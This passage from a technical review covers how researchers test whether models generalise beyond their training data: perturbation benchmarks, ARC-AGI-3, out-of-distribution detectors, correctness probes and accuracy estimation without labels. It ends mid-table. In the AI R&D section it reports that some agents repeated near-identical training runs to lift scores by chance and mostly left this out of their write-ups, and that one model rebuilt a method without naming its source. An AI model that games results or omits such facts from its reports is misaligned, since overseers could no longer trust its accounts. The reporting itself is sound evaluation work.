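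*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested older open models, such as Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, on the same 100 problems altered in seven ways, each at several strengths. The stronger models coped with most changes of format and wording, but the models did badly on questions with an impossible premise, which they should have declined to answer. Knowing how to solve the original problem doesn't help with these questions, and may even lead a model to calculate an answer anyway.

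*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Most of the leading closed models lost little accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 53% for the open model Nemotron-7B and 47% for a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, a difference that can't be seen from the scores alone.

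A score that stays steady when the names and numbers in a problem change is just as hard to interpret. The model may have learned a general method, or its training data may have contained many variations of the problem. Developers now often reword training examples on a large scale, so the changed problem may still closely resemble the training text.

### Counting how often something occurs

Larger numbers could cause errors because they occur less often in the training text. Before 2025, researchers tested such frequency effects on models with public training data by counting how often a term appeared and comparing the count with accuracy. The index behind OLMoTrace makes counting fast. It also gives the probability of the next word according to the training text alone:

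$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{count}(c\,w)}{\text{count}(c)}$$

The probability of the next word $w$ can be estimated from how often it follows $c$, the longest run of words immediately before it that occurs in the training text. If $c$ is "the capital of Australia is", which occurs 1,000 times, and "Canberra" follows it 850 times, the estimated probability of "Canberra" is 0.85. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this an infini-gram model, because the length of $c$ has no fixed limit.

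Długosz and colleagues couldn't count numbers in the training text of their models, so they used a substitute. They added up the logarithms of all the numbers written as digits in a problem:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

A problem with the numbers 3, 5 and 20 scores 2.5, and one with 30, 50 and 200 scores 5.5. The measure assumes that large numbers are rarer in text, but 1,000 is probably more common than 387 yet scores higher. Long numbers are also harder to calculate with, however often they occur, so the results can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

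Real counts have a similar weakness. A small town may appear in few documents, and questions about it may also be more obscure than questions about a capital city. The count for the town's name also doesn't show whether any document contains the requested fact. Counting documents that mention both the town and the answer is more informative, but it misses documents that express the fact in other words.

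### Perplexity

Counting requires the training text. Perplexity requires only the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of a new text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A text the model has memorised should have a perplexity close to 1.

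But a text can be predictable without having been in the training data. A list of the numbers from 4,001 to 4,100 has low perplexity because each number follows from the one before. A correct solution to a maths problem may have low perplexity because the model memorised the solution or can work out the next step. A text full of unusual names may have high perplexity even though the reasoning it requires is routine.

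Comparing the original with reworded versions removes some of this ambiguity. Suppose a problem has a perplexity of 4 and ten paraphrases average 12. Rewording should barely change how predictable the content is, so the gap suggests that the original wording was in the training data. If the original also scores about 12, that wording probably wasn't memorised, but the training data could still have contained the same problem in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that memorisation tests are unlikely to reveal the effect of such semantic duplicates, because the tests typically depend on matching strings. Many commercial services also don't give users the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

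### Problems newer than the training text

A problem published after the model's training data ends can't be in that data, but a very similar one can. A new exam question may differ from an old one only in its numbers, and a new research result may combine two textbook methods. Splitting protein structures by date has the same weakness.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test in which AI agents had to invent a new way to train a language model after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Each model received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, and had no internet access.

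The result is the share of the human method's gain that an agent achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for Sol's slower method and excluded gains from outside the rules. A more generous count gave 35%. Even so, Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. The full report (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let their scores improve by chance, and mostly left this out of their write-ups.

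By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, two newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the source, though it had searched the code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model fully matched the original result.

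The absence of SDPO from their training data can't fully explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed, because newer models that knew the method also fell short. At least part of the difficulty lies in carrying out the experiments. The test covers a single paper, so it can't show whether another method would have been easier to reinvent. New models soon train on the published answer, so a test of this kind stops being useful within months.

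### Success on unfamiliar games

The strongest evidence of wide generalisation comes from a benchmark designed to be new to every model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and has a few possible actions but no instructions, so must work out the rules and the goal. People with no special training can solve all the games.

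The score for a level is the number of actions a typical successful person needed divided by the number the model used, squared, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person gets 25%. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

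| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100%, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the score on the standard setup. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also have listed scores above 97%, so the rise isn't limited to one company. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which a model trying actions at random until something worked could not have done. These results are strong evidence that current models can learn the rules of games they have never played. They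 also count heavily against assuming that the largest models share the failures of small models on letter puzzles.

The games' designers had no way to compare the games with the models' training data, so they could not measure how far the games were from it. They did check that the games differed from one another, by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. If the separate programs had 400 and 600 lines, a joint program of 500 lines or fewer would mean that the games were too similar. The designers also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games and made the private games different from the public ones.

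That distance may also have shrunk during the year. The format has been public since March, and a developer can generate many similar games for training. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this probably happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether by accident or on purpose. In one test, Gemini 3's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

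The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a similar doubt about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on similar games could explain this pattern, but the results don't establish that Anthropic trained on them. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the later gains are equally narrow.

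Low scores on the benchmark are also a poor measure of how far the games are from a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize changed how the model kept track of its earlier reasoning, although the games and the training data stayed the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol.

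### Proofs of open problems

How hard a task is for people is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard but solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol's successor scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, links the proof to Claude and to Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

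Nobody had a proof of these theorems before, so the models can't have copied one from their training text. But a new proof can consist largely of familiar steps. Suppose a proof applies five results in sequence, each chosen from a list of 1,000 known results. There are $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ possible sequences, over thirty times the number of tokens in a 30-trillion-token training set. Nearly all of these sequences must be absent from the training set, even if each of the 1,000 results appears there many times. Whether the successful sequence counts as new therefore depends on whether we compare whole proofs or single steps.

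A model that proved a theorem because it knew the individual steps well may fail on an easier problem that depends on one unfamiliar step, while a model that can also invent steps should do better there. A correct proof alone doesn't show which kind of model produced it. To find out, a researcher would have to search the training text for the closest match to each step, then test the model on other problems whose steps have fewer or weaker matches. This is possible for Olmo, whose training data are public, but the training text of the models that prove open theorems is secret.

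## Does the model itself show that a case is unfamiliar?

An evaluator who can't search the training data may still find warning signs in the model itself. Out-of-distribution detectors score each input using the model's output or internal values, and flag inputs whose scores cross a threshold. Most need no retraining or examples of unfamiliar data, so they are easy to add to a finished model.

### Scores from the output

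A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, then converts the logits $z_1,\ldots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest detector flags an input when its highest class probability, $\max_c p_c$, is low. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks gives a photograph logits of 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the probability of "cat" is 148.4/158.5 = 0.94.

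Another photograph with logits of 2, −1 and −2 also gets 0.94, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The energy score takes their overall level into account:

$$E = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

It is 5.07 for the first photograph and 2.07 for the other, so a threshold of 3 would flag only the latter.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Its members may disagree about an unfamiliar input because nothing in the training data settled the answer. If $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$ is the uncertainty of a prediction, the disagreement is

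$$H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

Suppose two models give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with "dog" as the only alternative. The average prediction is 0.5, which has a total uncertainty of 0.693. Each model's prediction has an uncertainty of 0.325, and the difference, 0.368, measures their disagreement. If both models had predicted 0.5, as they might for a blurred photograph, the total uncertainty would still be 0.693 but the disagreement would be zero.

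### Scores from internal features

Just before the logits, a network represents the input as a list of numbers, its features. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far these are from the centre of the nearest training class:

$$D = \min_c\,(e-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu_c)$$

Here $e$ is the new input's feature list, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely the training features spread in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, and the averages are (0, 0) for cats and (10, 0) for dogs. For a new photograph at (4, 3), the formula gives $4^2/4 + 3^2/1 = 13$ for cats and $6^2/4 + 3^2/1 = 18$ for dogs, so $D$ is the smaller value, 13.

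A nearest-neighbour detector uses individual training cases instead of class centres. Its score is $\lVert e - e_{(k)} \rVert$, the distance to the $k$-th closest training case. If the training cases are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (10, 0), their distances from the new photograph are 5, 3 and 6.7, so the score is 3 for $k=1$ and 5 for $k=2$. Both detectors require features from the training data, so outsiders can't use them on a model whose training data are secret.

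### The early detectors and how researchers score them

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a network's highest class probability tends to be lower for images of classes missing from its training data, and they proposed it as a baseline for detecting such images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) describes some of the methods that followed. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters each input to raise the model's confidence, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the model to give every class the same probability on them. The Mahalanobis detector dates from 2018, the energy score from 2020 and the nearest-neighbour version for deep networks from 2022.

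Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, which here is the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. If a detector gives three familiar inputs familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones scores of 0.7 and 0.5, it ranks five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a user needs one to decide which inputs to accept. Many papers therefore also set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass too. This share is usually called FPR@95, though "false-pass rate" is a plainer name.

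### Uncertainty and distance are different from unfamiliarity

In July 2025, Li and colleagues argued that no adjustment can fix scores based on a model's outputs or features, because these scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Output scores measure how unsure the model is about which label to choose, and feature distances measure whether the input produces unusual features. An unfamiliar input can produce a confident label and ordinary features.

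To demonstrate the problem with features, researchers trained a small network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because a network can separate cats from vehicles without learning what separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the variation within each class tends to shrink towards zero as training continues, which makes this problem worse. Features lose even more detail when all the training images come from a single domain.

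Models can also be uncertain about familiar images. Many photographs in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with a thousand classes, contain objects from several classes, so a good model should divide its probability among them. When Li and colleagues used scores based on uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from images in ImageNet-OOD, which show other kinds of object, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, ImageNet models were as confident about photographs of striped textures as about familiar images. *CORE* (2026), which is unrelated to the CORE score for ligand poses, points out that detectors that use only the logits can't detect an unfamiliar input that produces confident logits.

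Using the highest class probability to detect unfamiliar images gave an average false-pass rate of 66.5% across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images. The table compares ResNet-50, a standard network, with the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale image data.

| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50, highest probability | ResNet-50, energy | DINOv2, highest probability | DINOv2, energy |
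|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 78% | 56% | 47% |
| Textures | 66% | 59% | 48% | 39% |
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 70% | 68% | 45% | 38% |

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in text. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but four scores based on its output failed to flag most unfamiliar sentence pairs. They missed 95 to 96% of the pairs in SNLI, which come from image captions, and 83 to 88% of those in QNLI, which come from questions about Wikipedia.

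### Larger models, hybrid scores and outlier training

Detection improved only slowly with model size, as the table shows. To estimate the best any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last-layer features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no access to the unfamiliar ones in training. Even with the largest model, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call the shortfall irreducible, but that holds only for linear classifiers that use those features. A more flexible detector, or one that uses earlier layers, might do better.

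Real detectors did worse than this classifier, largely because they have no information about which features matter. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions among the features, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by over ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and nature photographs. So a developer can't choose the directions in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar data will arrive.

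Some of the apparent benefit of scale comes from familiarity with the source of the test images. AUROC jumped for models whose earlier training had included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images hardly changed. A model's accuracy isn't a dependable guide to how well it detects unfamiliar images either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training method. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version's 76% (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, greater accuracy brought no further benefit and perhaps a slight loss (−0.08).

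Hybrid scores, which combine features with logits, improved detection of textures for some models but gave no consistent advantage on nature photographs or ImageNet-OOD. This is because an unfamiliar input with ordinary features also gets ordinary logits.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests in which the unfamiliar images showed new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the training outliers. It also lowered the model's accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes, where the model should have kept working. Adding a "something else" class had a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "something else". It classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but often not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Diers and Pigorsch are more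 optimistic because their detector learned from food photographs and also worked on other unrelated collections. The two results are compatible if unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect when they are far from every training class.

The problem with ensembles is that their members disagree less as the amount of familiar training data grows, even on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that a statistical equivalent of an ensemble became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training data increased. They varied only the network's last layer, so members that differ throughout the network may keep more of their disagreement.

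### The case for keeping the detectors

The best reply to this critique is that users need to avoid relying on wrong predictions, and they rarely need to know whether an input comes from a different distribution. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes judging detectors with this aim in mind, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. By this standard, a detector is right to flag a familiar photograph that is ambiguous, and right to let through unfamiliar inputs that the model still predicts accurately. SNLI, for example, has the same three possible answers as BART's training data, and a detector that lets its sentences through does no harm if BART is still accurate on them. But the reply doesn't excuse every failure, because some confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs are wrong. Li and colleagues also trained a network on cars and trucks, and it confidently labelled dogs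 as trucks.

A weak detector can also be useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the threshold lets through 95% of the familiar ones, or 855. If 66.5% of the unfamiliar inputs also pass, or about 67, they make up about 7% of the accepted inputs, down only from 10% of all inputs. If 20% of them pass, they make up about 2%.

Detectors can reach rates near 20% on some benchmarks, and they are still improving. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances, because an unfamiliar input whose features are all small can otherwise seem close to the training data. This change improved detection consistently across models, training methods and sets of unfamiliar images.

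The improvement is smaller on a new and harder benchmark. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its thousand classes but were originally labelled as one of them. One is a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. Because these images come from the same source as the familiar ones, a detector can't rely on differences in style or image quality. The false-pass rate was between 64.4% and 80.2% for eight models trained on ImageNet's classes, using the best of 21 detectors for each model. For one of these models, EVA02-L, the rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier benchmark, which puts its NINCO rate at roughly 17 to 21%. These rates are optimistic because the best detector was chosen using the test results.

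These 655 images are hard partly because they once fooled human labellers. Detectors may also miss them because ImageNet's training images went through similar labelling and probably include similar mistakes, so the model may have learned from other fish labelled as rays. In that case, the images show a new class but don't come from a new distribution, and a detector that accepts them as in-distribution is correct.

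Other benchmark errors can make detectors look worse than they are. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for one detector on a collection of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. But the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911. The corrected tests still support part of the critique by Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a classifier given examples of the unfamiliar data scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The model therefore contained information about unfamiliarity that the detectors did not use.

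The best choice of detector also depends on the data. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), a comparison across 17 image domains, the Mahalanobis detector had the lowest average error but failed almost completely on ImageNet. Another detector, NegLabel, had the best worst-case result but did badly on two simpler datasets, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Good performance in one domain is therefore only weak evidence that a detector will work well in another.

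### Why modelling the inputs doesn't settle the matter

A generative model can learn the distribution of the inputs themselves and estimate the density $p(x)$, roughly how common inputs like $x$ are in the training data. Flagging inputs with low density seems to address the original question directly. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)}$$

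and the density gives only the denominator.

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs are from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the familiar data would give 2 and −2 the same density, 0.054, so that density can't be used to distinguish them. Yet 2 is 7.4 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely.

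A density also depends on details that may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density model would therefore rate any dog as far more suspicious than any cat, even though breed doesn't matter to someone who wants to detect other animals.

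In their experiments, better models of the familiar data were sometimes worse at detecting unfamiliar data. As they made the statistical model behind the Mahalanobis detector fit the training features less closely, the detector got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, detected nature photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct despite never having trained on them.

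Another approach is to check whether an input has typical properties instead of a high density. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, for example, nearly all samples lie at about the same distance from the centre. A point at the centre has the highest density, but its distance is atypical. The average of its coordinates is still typical, so the result depends on which property the developer checks. The right choice depends on the unfamiliar data.

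### Do correctness estimators for language models transfer?

Research on language models has mostly tried to predict whether an answer is correct, not whether the question resembles the training data. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values for questions whose answers researchers have marked right or wrong. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A probe is also a learned predictor, so it can fail on new data in the same way as the model it monitors.

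In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) found that probes transferred poorly between tasks. They trained probes for Llama2-7B on factual questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. AUROC was 0.72 to 0.80 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.52 to 0.73 on other datasets. Probes for Mistral-7B transferred somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 on the multiple-choice datasets. Adding general measures, such as the probabilities of the words in the answer, usually helped but sometimes made transfer worse.

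Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *DRIFT*. They trained a probe for Qwen-2.5-7B on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others. AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 when the probe saw only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also saw the answer. These datasets are more alike than Ha and Vo's, since all four test knowledge and three ask for open answers. That may explain part of the improvement, but the probe is probably stronger too. When trained and tested on the same trivia dataset, TriviaQA, it scored 0.89 for a chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Ha and Vo used, compared with 0.80 for their probe. The *DRIFT* probe is a small neural network that uses the values for many words, so it may find signals that Ha and Vo's simpler method, based on the last word of the answer, misses.

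More varied training can also improve transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on a single dataset, TruthfulQA, and they scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three others. The internal values contained information about correctness on every dataset, but each probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised AUROC for all five instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. Mistral-7B gained 42 and 33 points on two of the test sets. GPT-2 models, which are older and had no such training, gained at most about five points. Ha and Vo also trained on two datasets and tested on a third, but found little improvement.

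Changing the subject matter can also make confidence predictors less reliable. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they transfer reliably between datasets in the same domain, especially factual recall, but much less reliably from factual recall to mathematics.

Someone who wants to know how likely an answer is to be right needs confidence that matches accuracy, as well as a good ranking. The usual measure of calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, their gap is 0.20. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to report calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. These models had lower calibration error than competing methods on science questions from GPQA and on TriviaQA, though some competitors were slightly better at separating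 right answers from wrong ones.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, trained a confidence predictor without any correct answers. They sampled two answers to each question and trained the predictor to estimate whether the answers would agree. When the language or dataset changed after this training, calibration errors were:

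| Method | Average error after the change |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.236 |
| Probabilities of the words in the response | 0.175 |
| Predictor trained on agreement | 0.110 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 0.074 |

The last method takes 100 times as much computation per question. Zollo and colleagues also tried adjusting word probabilities to match agreement on one dataset. When they moved between mathematics datasets, this adjustment raised the calibration error from 0.101 to 0.140. Like the CORE score for ligand poses, all the agreement methods miss errors that a model repeats every time.

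### Confidence in protein structures

AlphaFold and related models report a confidence score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100, for each part of a structure. This is the model's estimate of the LDDT score that part would get when compared with the true structure. LDDT works like LDDT-PLI, the score from Runs N' Poses, but checks distances within the protein instead of between protein and ligand. If eight of a residue's ten distances to its neighbours pass all four accuracy checks and the other two pass half of them, the score is $(8 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5)/10 = 0.9$, or 90. The model learns to predict LDDT from its training structures, where the true distances are known.

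Users commonly treat a predicted structure as very reliable where its pLDDT is above 90, and avoid interpreting its shape where the score is below 50. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a protein is unfamiliar. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and low confidence is appropriate there even if the training data contain many similar stretches. A high score covers only the local structure, so two halves of a protein can each score 95 even when the model has placed them wrongly relative to each other. To judge the position of a ligand, users need a score such as ipTM, whose best cut-off differs from model to model.

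In September 2026, Jang and colleagues reported a possible warning sign inside co-folding models. Before it produces coordinates, a co-folding model builds a list of numbers for each pair of building blocks in the complex. Jang and colleagues measured the magnitude of these lists where the molecules meet, using their standard deviation. For example, the standard deviation is 3 for a list of 3, −3, 3 and −3, and 0.5 for a list of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Failed predictions tended to have smaller magnitudes than successful ones, and the pattern remained after the researchers converted the lists from different models to a common form.

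The finding describes groups of predictions and gives no cut-off for a single one. It also links small magnitudes to failure, not to distance from the training data, and a complex could be hard to predict for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Researchers could test whether the magnitude indicates unfamiliarity by comparing it across the similarity bins of Runs N' Poses, separately for right and wrong predictions.

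## Can accuracy on new data be estimated without correct answers?

It may be possible to estimate how many of a model's predictions are wrong without knowing which ones. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier might want to know how accurate it is on the hospital's own X-rays. The hospital might have thousands of these without labels, along with a set of labelled X-rays from the developer's source. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate accuracy from such data, and each works only if some pattern in the labelled data also holds in the new data.

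### Correcting the average confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, the mean of the highest class probability it assigns to each input. This would be exact if confidence always matched accuracy, but classifiers are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, corrected the estimate using the difference of confidences (DoC):

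$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{acc}_{val} - (\text{conf}_{val} - \text{conf}_{new})$$

The validation data are labelled cases from the same source as the training data that the developers kept out of training. Suppose the model is right on 90% of them with an average confidence of 94%, and its average confidence on the new data is 80%. Confidence is 14 points lower on the new data, so the estimated accuracy is also 14 points lower, at 76%. This estimate is correct only if the model is overconfident by 4 points on the new data, as it is on the validation data.

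A second version uses labelled examples of shifted data to learn how much accuracy to subtract for a given drop in confidence. Guillory and colleagues fitted it on artificially altered ImageNet photographs and tested it on natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames, where its accuracy estimates had about half the error of the other methods. Standard measures of the distance between two datasets worked on the artificial shifts, but on the natural ones they gave less accurate estimates than simply using the average confidence.

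A single correction for overconfidence can also give a wrong estimate when overconfidence differs between classes. Suppose a model labels 90% of validation cases "healthy", with 95% confidence and 95% accuracy, and 10% "ill", with 90% confidence but 60% accuracy. Overall, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 3 points. If it labels half of the new cases "ill", and its confidence for each label stays the same, DoC estimates an accuracy of 89.5%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes correcting each class separately, which gives 77.5%.

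### Counting the confident cases

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a cut-off. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the validation data.
2. Find the confidence cut-off that the same share of validation cases exceeds.
3. Count the share of new cases that exceed this cut-off, and use it as the estimated accuracy.

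If validation accuracy is 90%, the cut-off is the confidence that 90% of validation cases exceed, say 0.65. If 72% of the new cases exceed 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 72%. This estimate is correct if the number of wrong predictions above the cut-off equals the number of right ones below it. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.99 adds no more to the estimate than one with 0.70, whereas it would add more to an average of the confidences.

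### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two models separately on the same data and use the share of new cases on which they disagree as the estimated error. This misses any mistake that both models make.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement less directly. They took many neural networks and measured how often each pair gave the same label, first on familiar data and then on new data. On a suitable scale, the points for all the pairs often fell on a straight line. The networks' accuracies also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An evaluator can therefore fit the line to agreement, which requires no labels for the new data, and use it to convert a model's validation accuracy:

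$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{new}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{val}) + b$$

$a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the agreement line, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. For CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of a standard collection of small photographs, $a$ was 0.857 and $b$ was −0.205. A model with 90% validation accuracy would have an estimated accuracy of 81.4% on it, compared with 80.6% from the line through the true accuracies.

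An evaluator can check without labels whether the agreement points fall on a line. If they don't, the estimate may be unreliable. A fuller version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on eight datasets where the points fell on a line, and about 5 points on images of tumour tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where they didn't. However, a close fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The 3.9-point error came from a dataset whose agreement points fell almost perfectly on a line, but the slope of that line differed from that of the accuracy line. The two lines also matched only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

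### Matching predictions with the expected labels

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, start from the mix of labels in the familiar data. Suppose the familiar photographs are half cats and half dogs. On ten new photographs, the model predicts "cat" eight times and "dog" twice, each time with a confidence of 0.9. Its average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. But if the new photographs are also half cats and half dogs, at least three of the "cat" predictions must be wrong, so the error is at least 30%.

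The method, confidence optimal transport (COT), turns this reasoning into a matching problem. A program assigns five "cat" and five "dog" labels to the ten photographs. The penalty for each photograph is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the assigned label, and the program minimizes the total penalty. Seven photographs get the label the model predicted, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and three must get the other label, with a penalty of 0.9 each. The average penalty is $(0.7 + 2.7)/10 = 0.34$, so the estimated accuracy is 66%.

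A variant called COTT uses the share of costs above a cut-off instead of their average. It sets the cut-off so that this share matches the known error rate on the validation data. If the cut-off is 0.5, three of the ten costs exceed it, so the estimated accuracy is 70%.

Lu and colleagues compared the methods on many datasets. The table gives each method's average estimation error in percentage points. For ATC, it shows the stronger version, which uses all the class probabilities instead of only the highest.

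| New data | Average confidence | DoC | Two-model agreement | ATC | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
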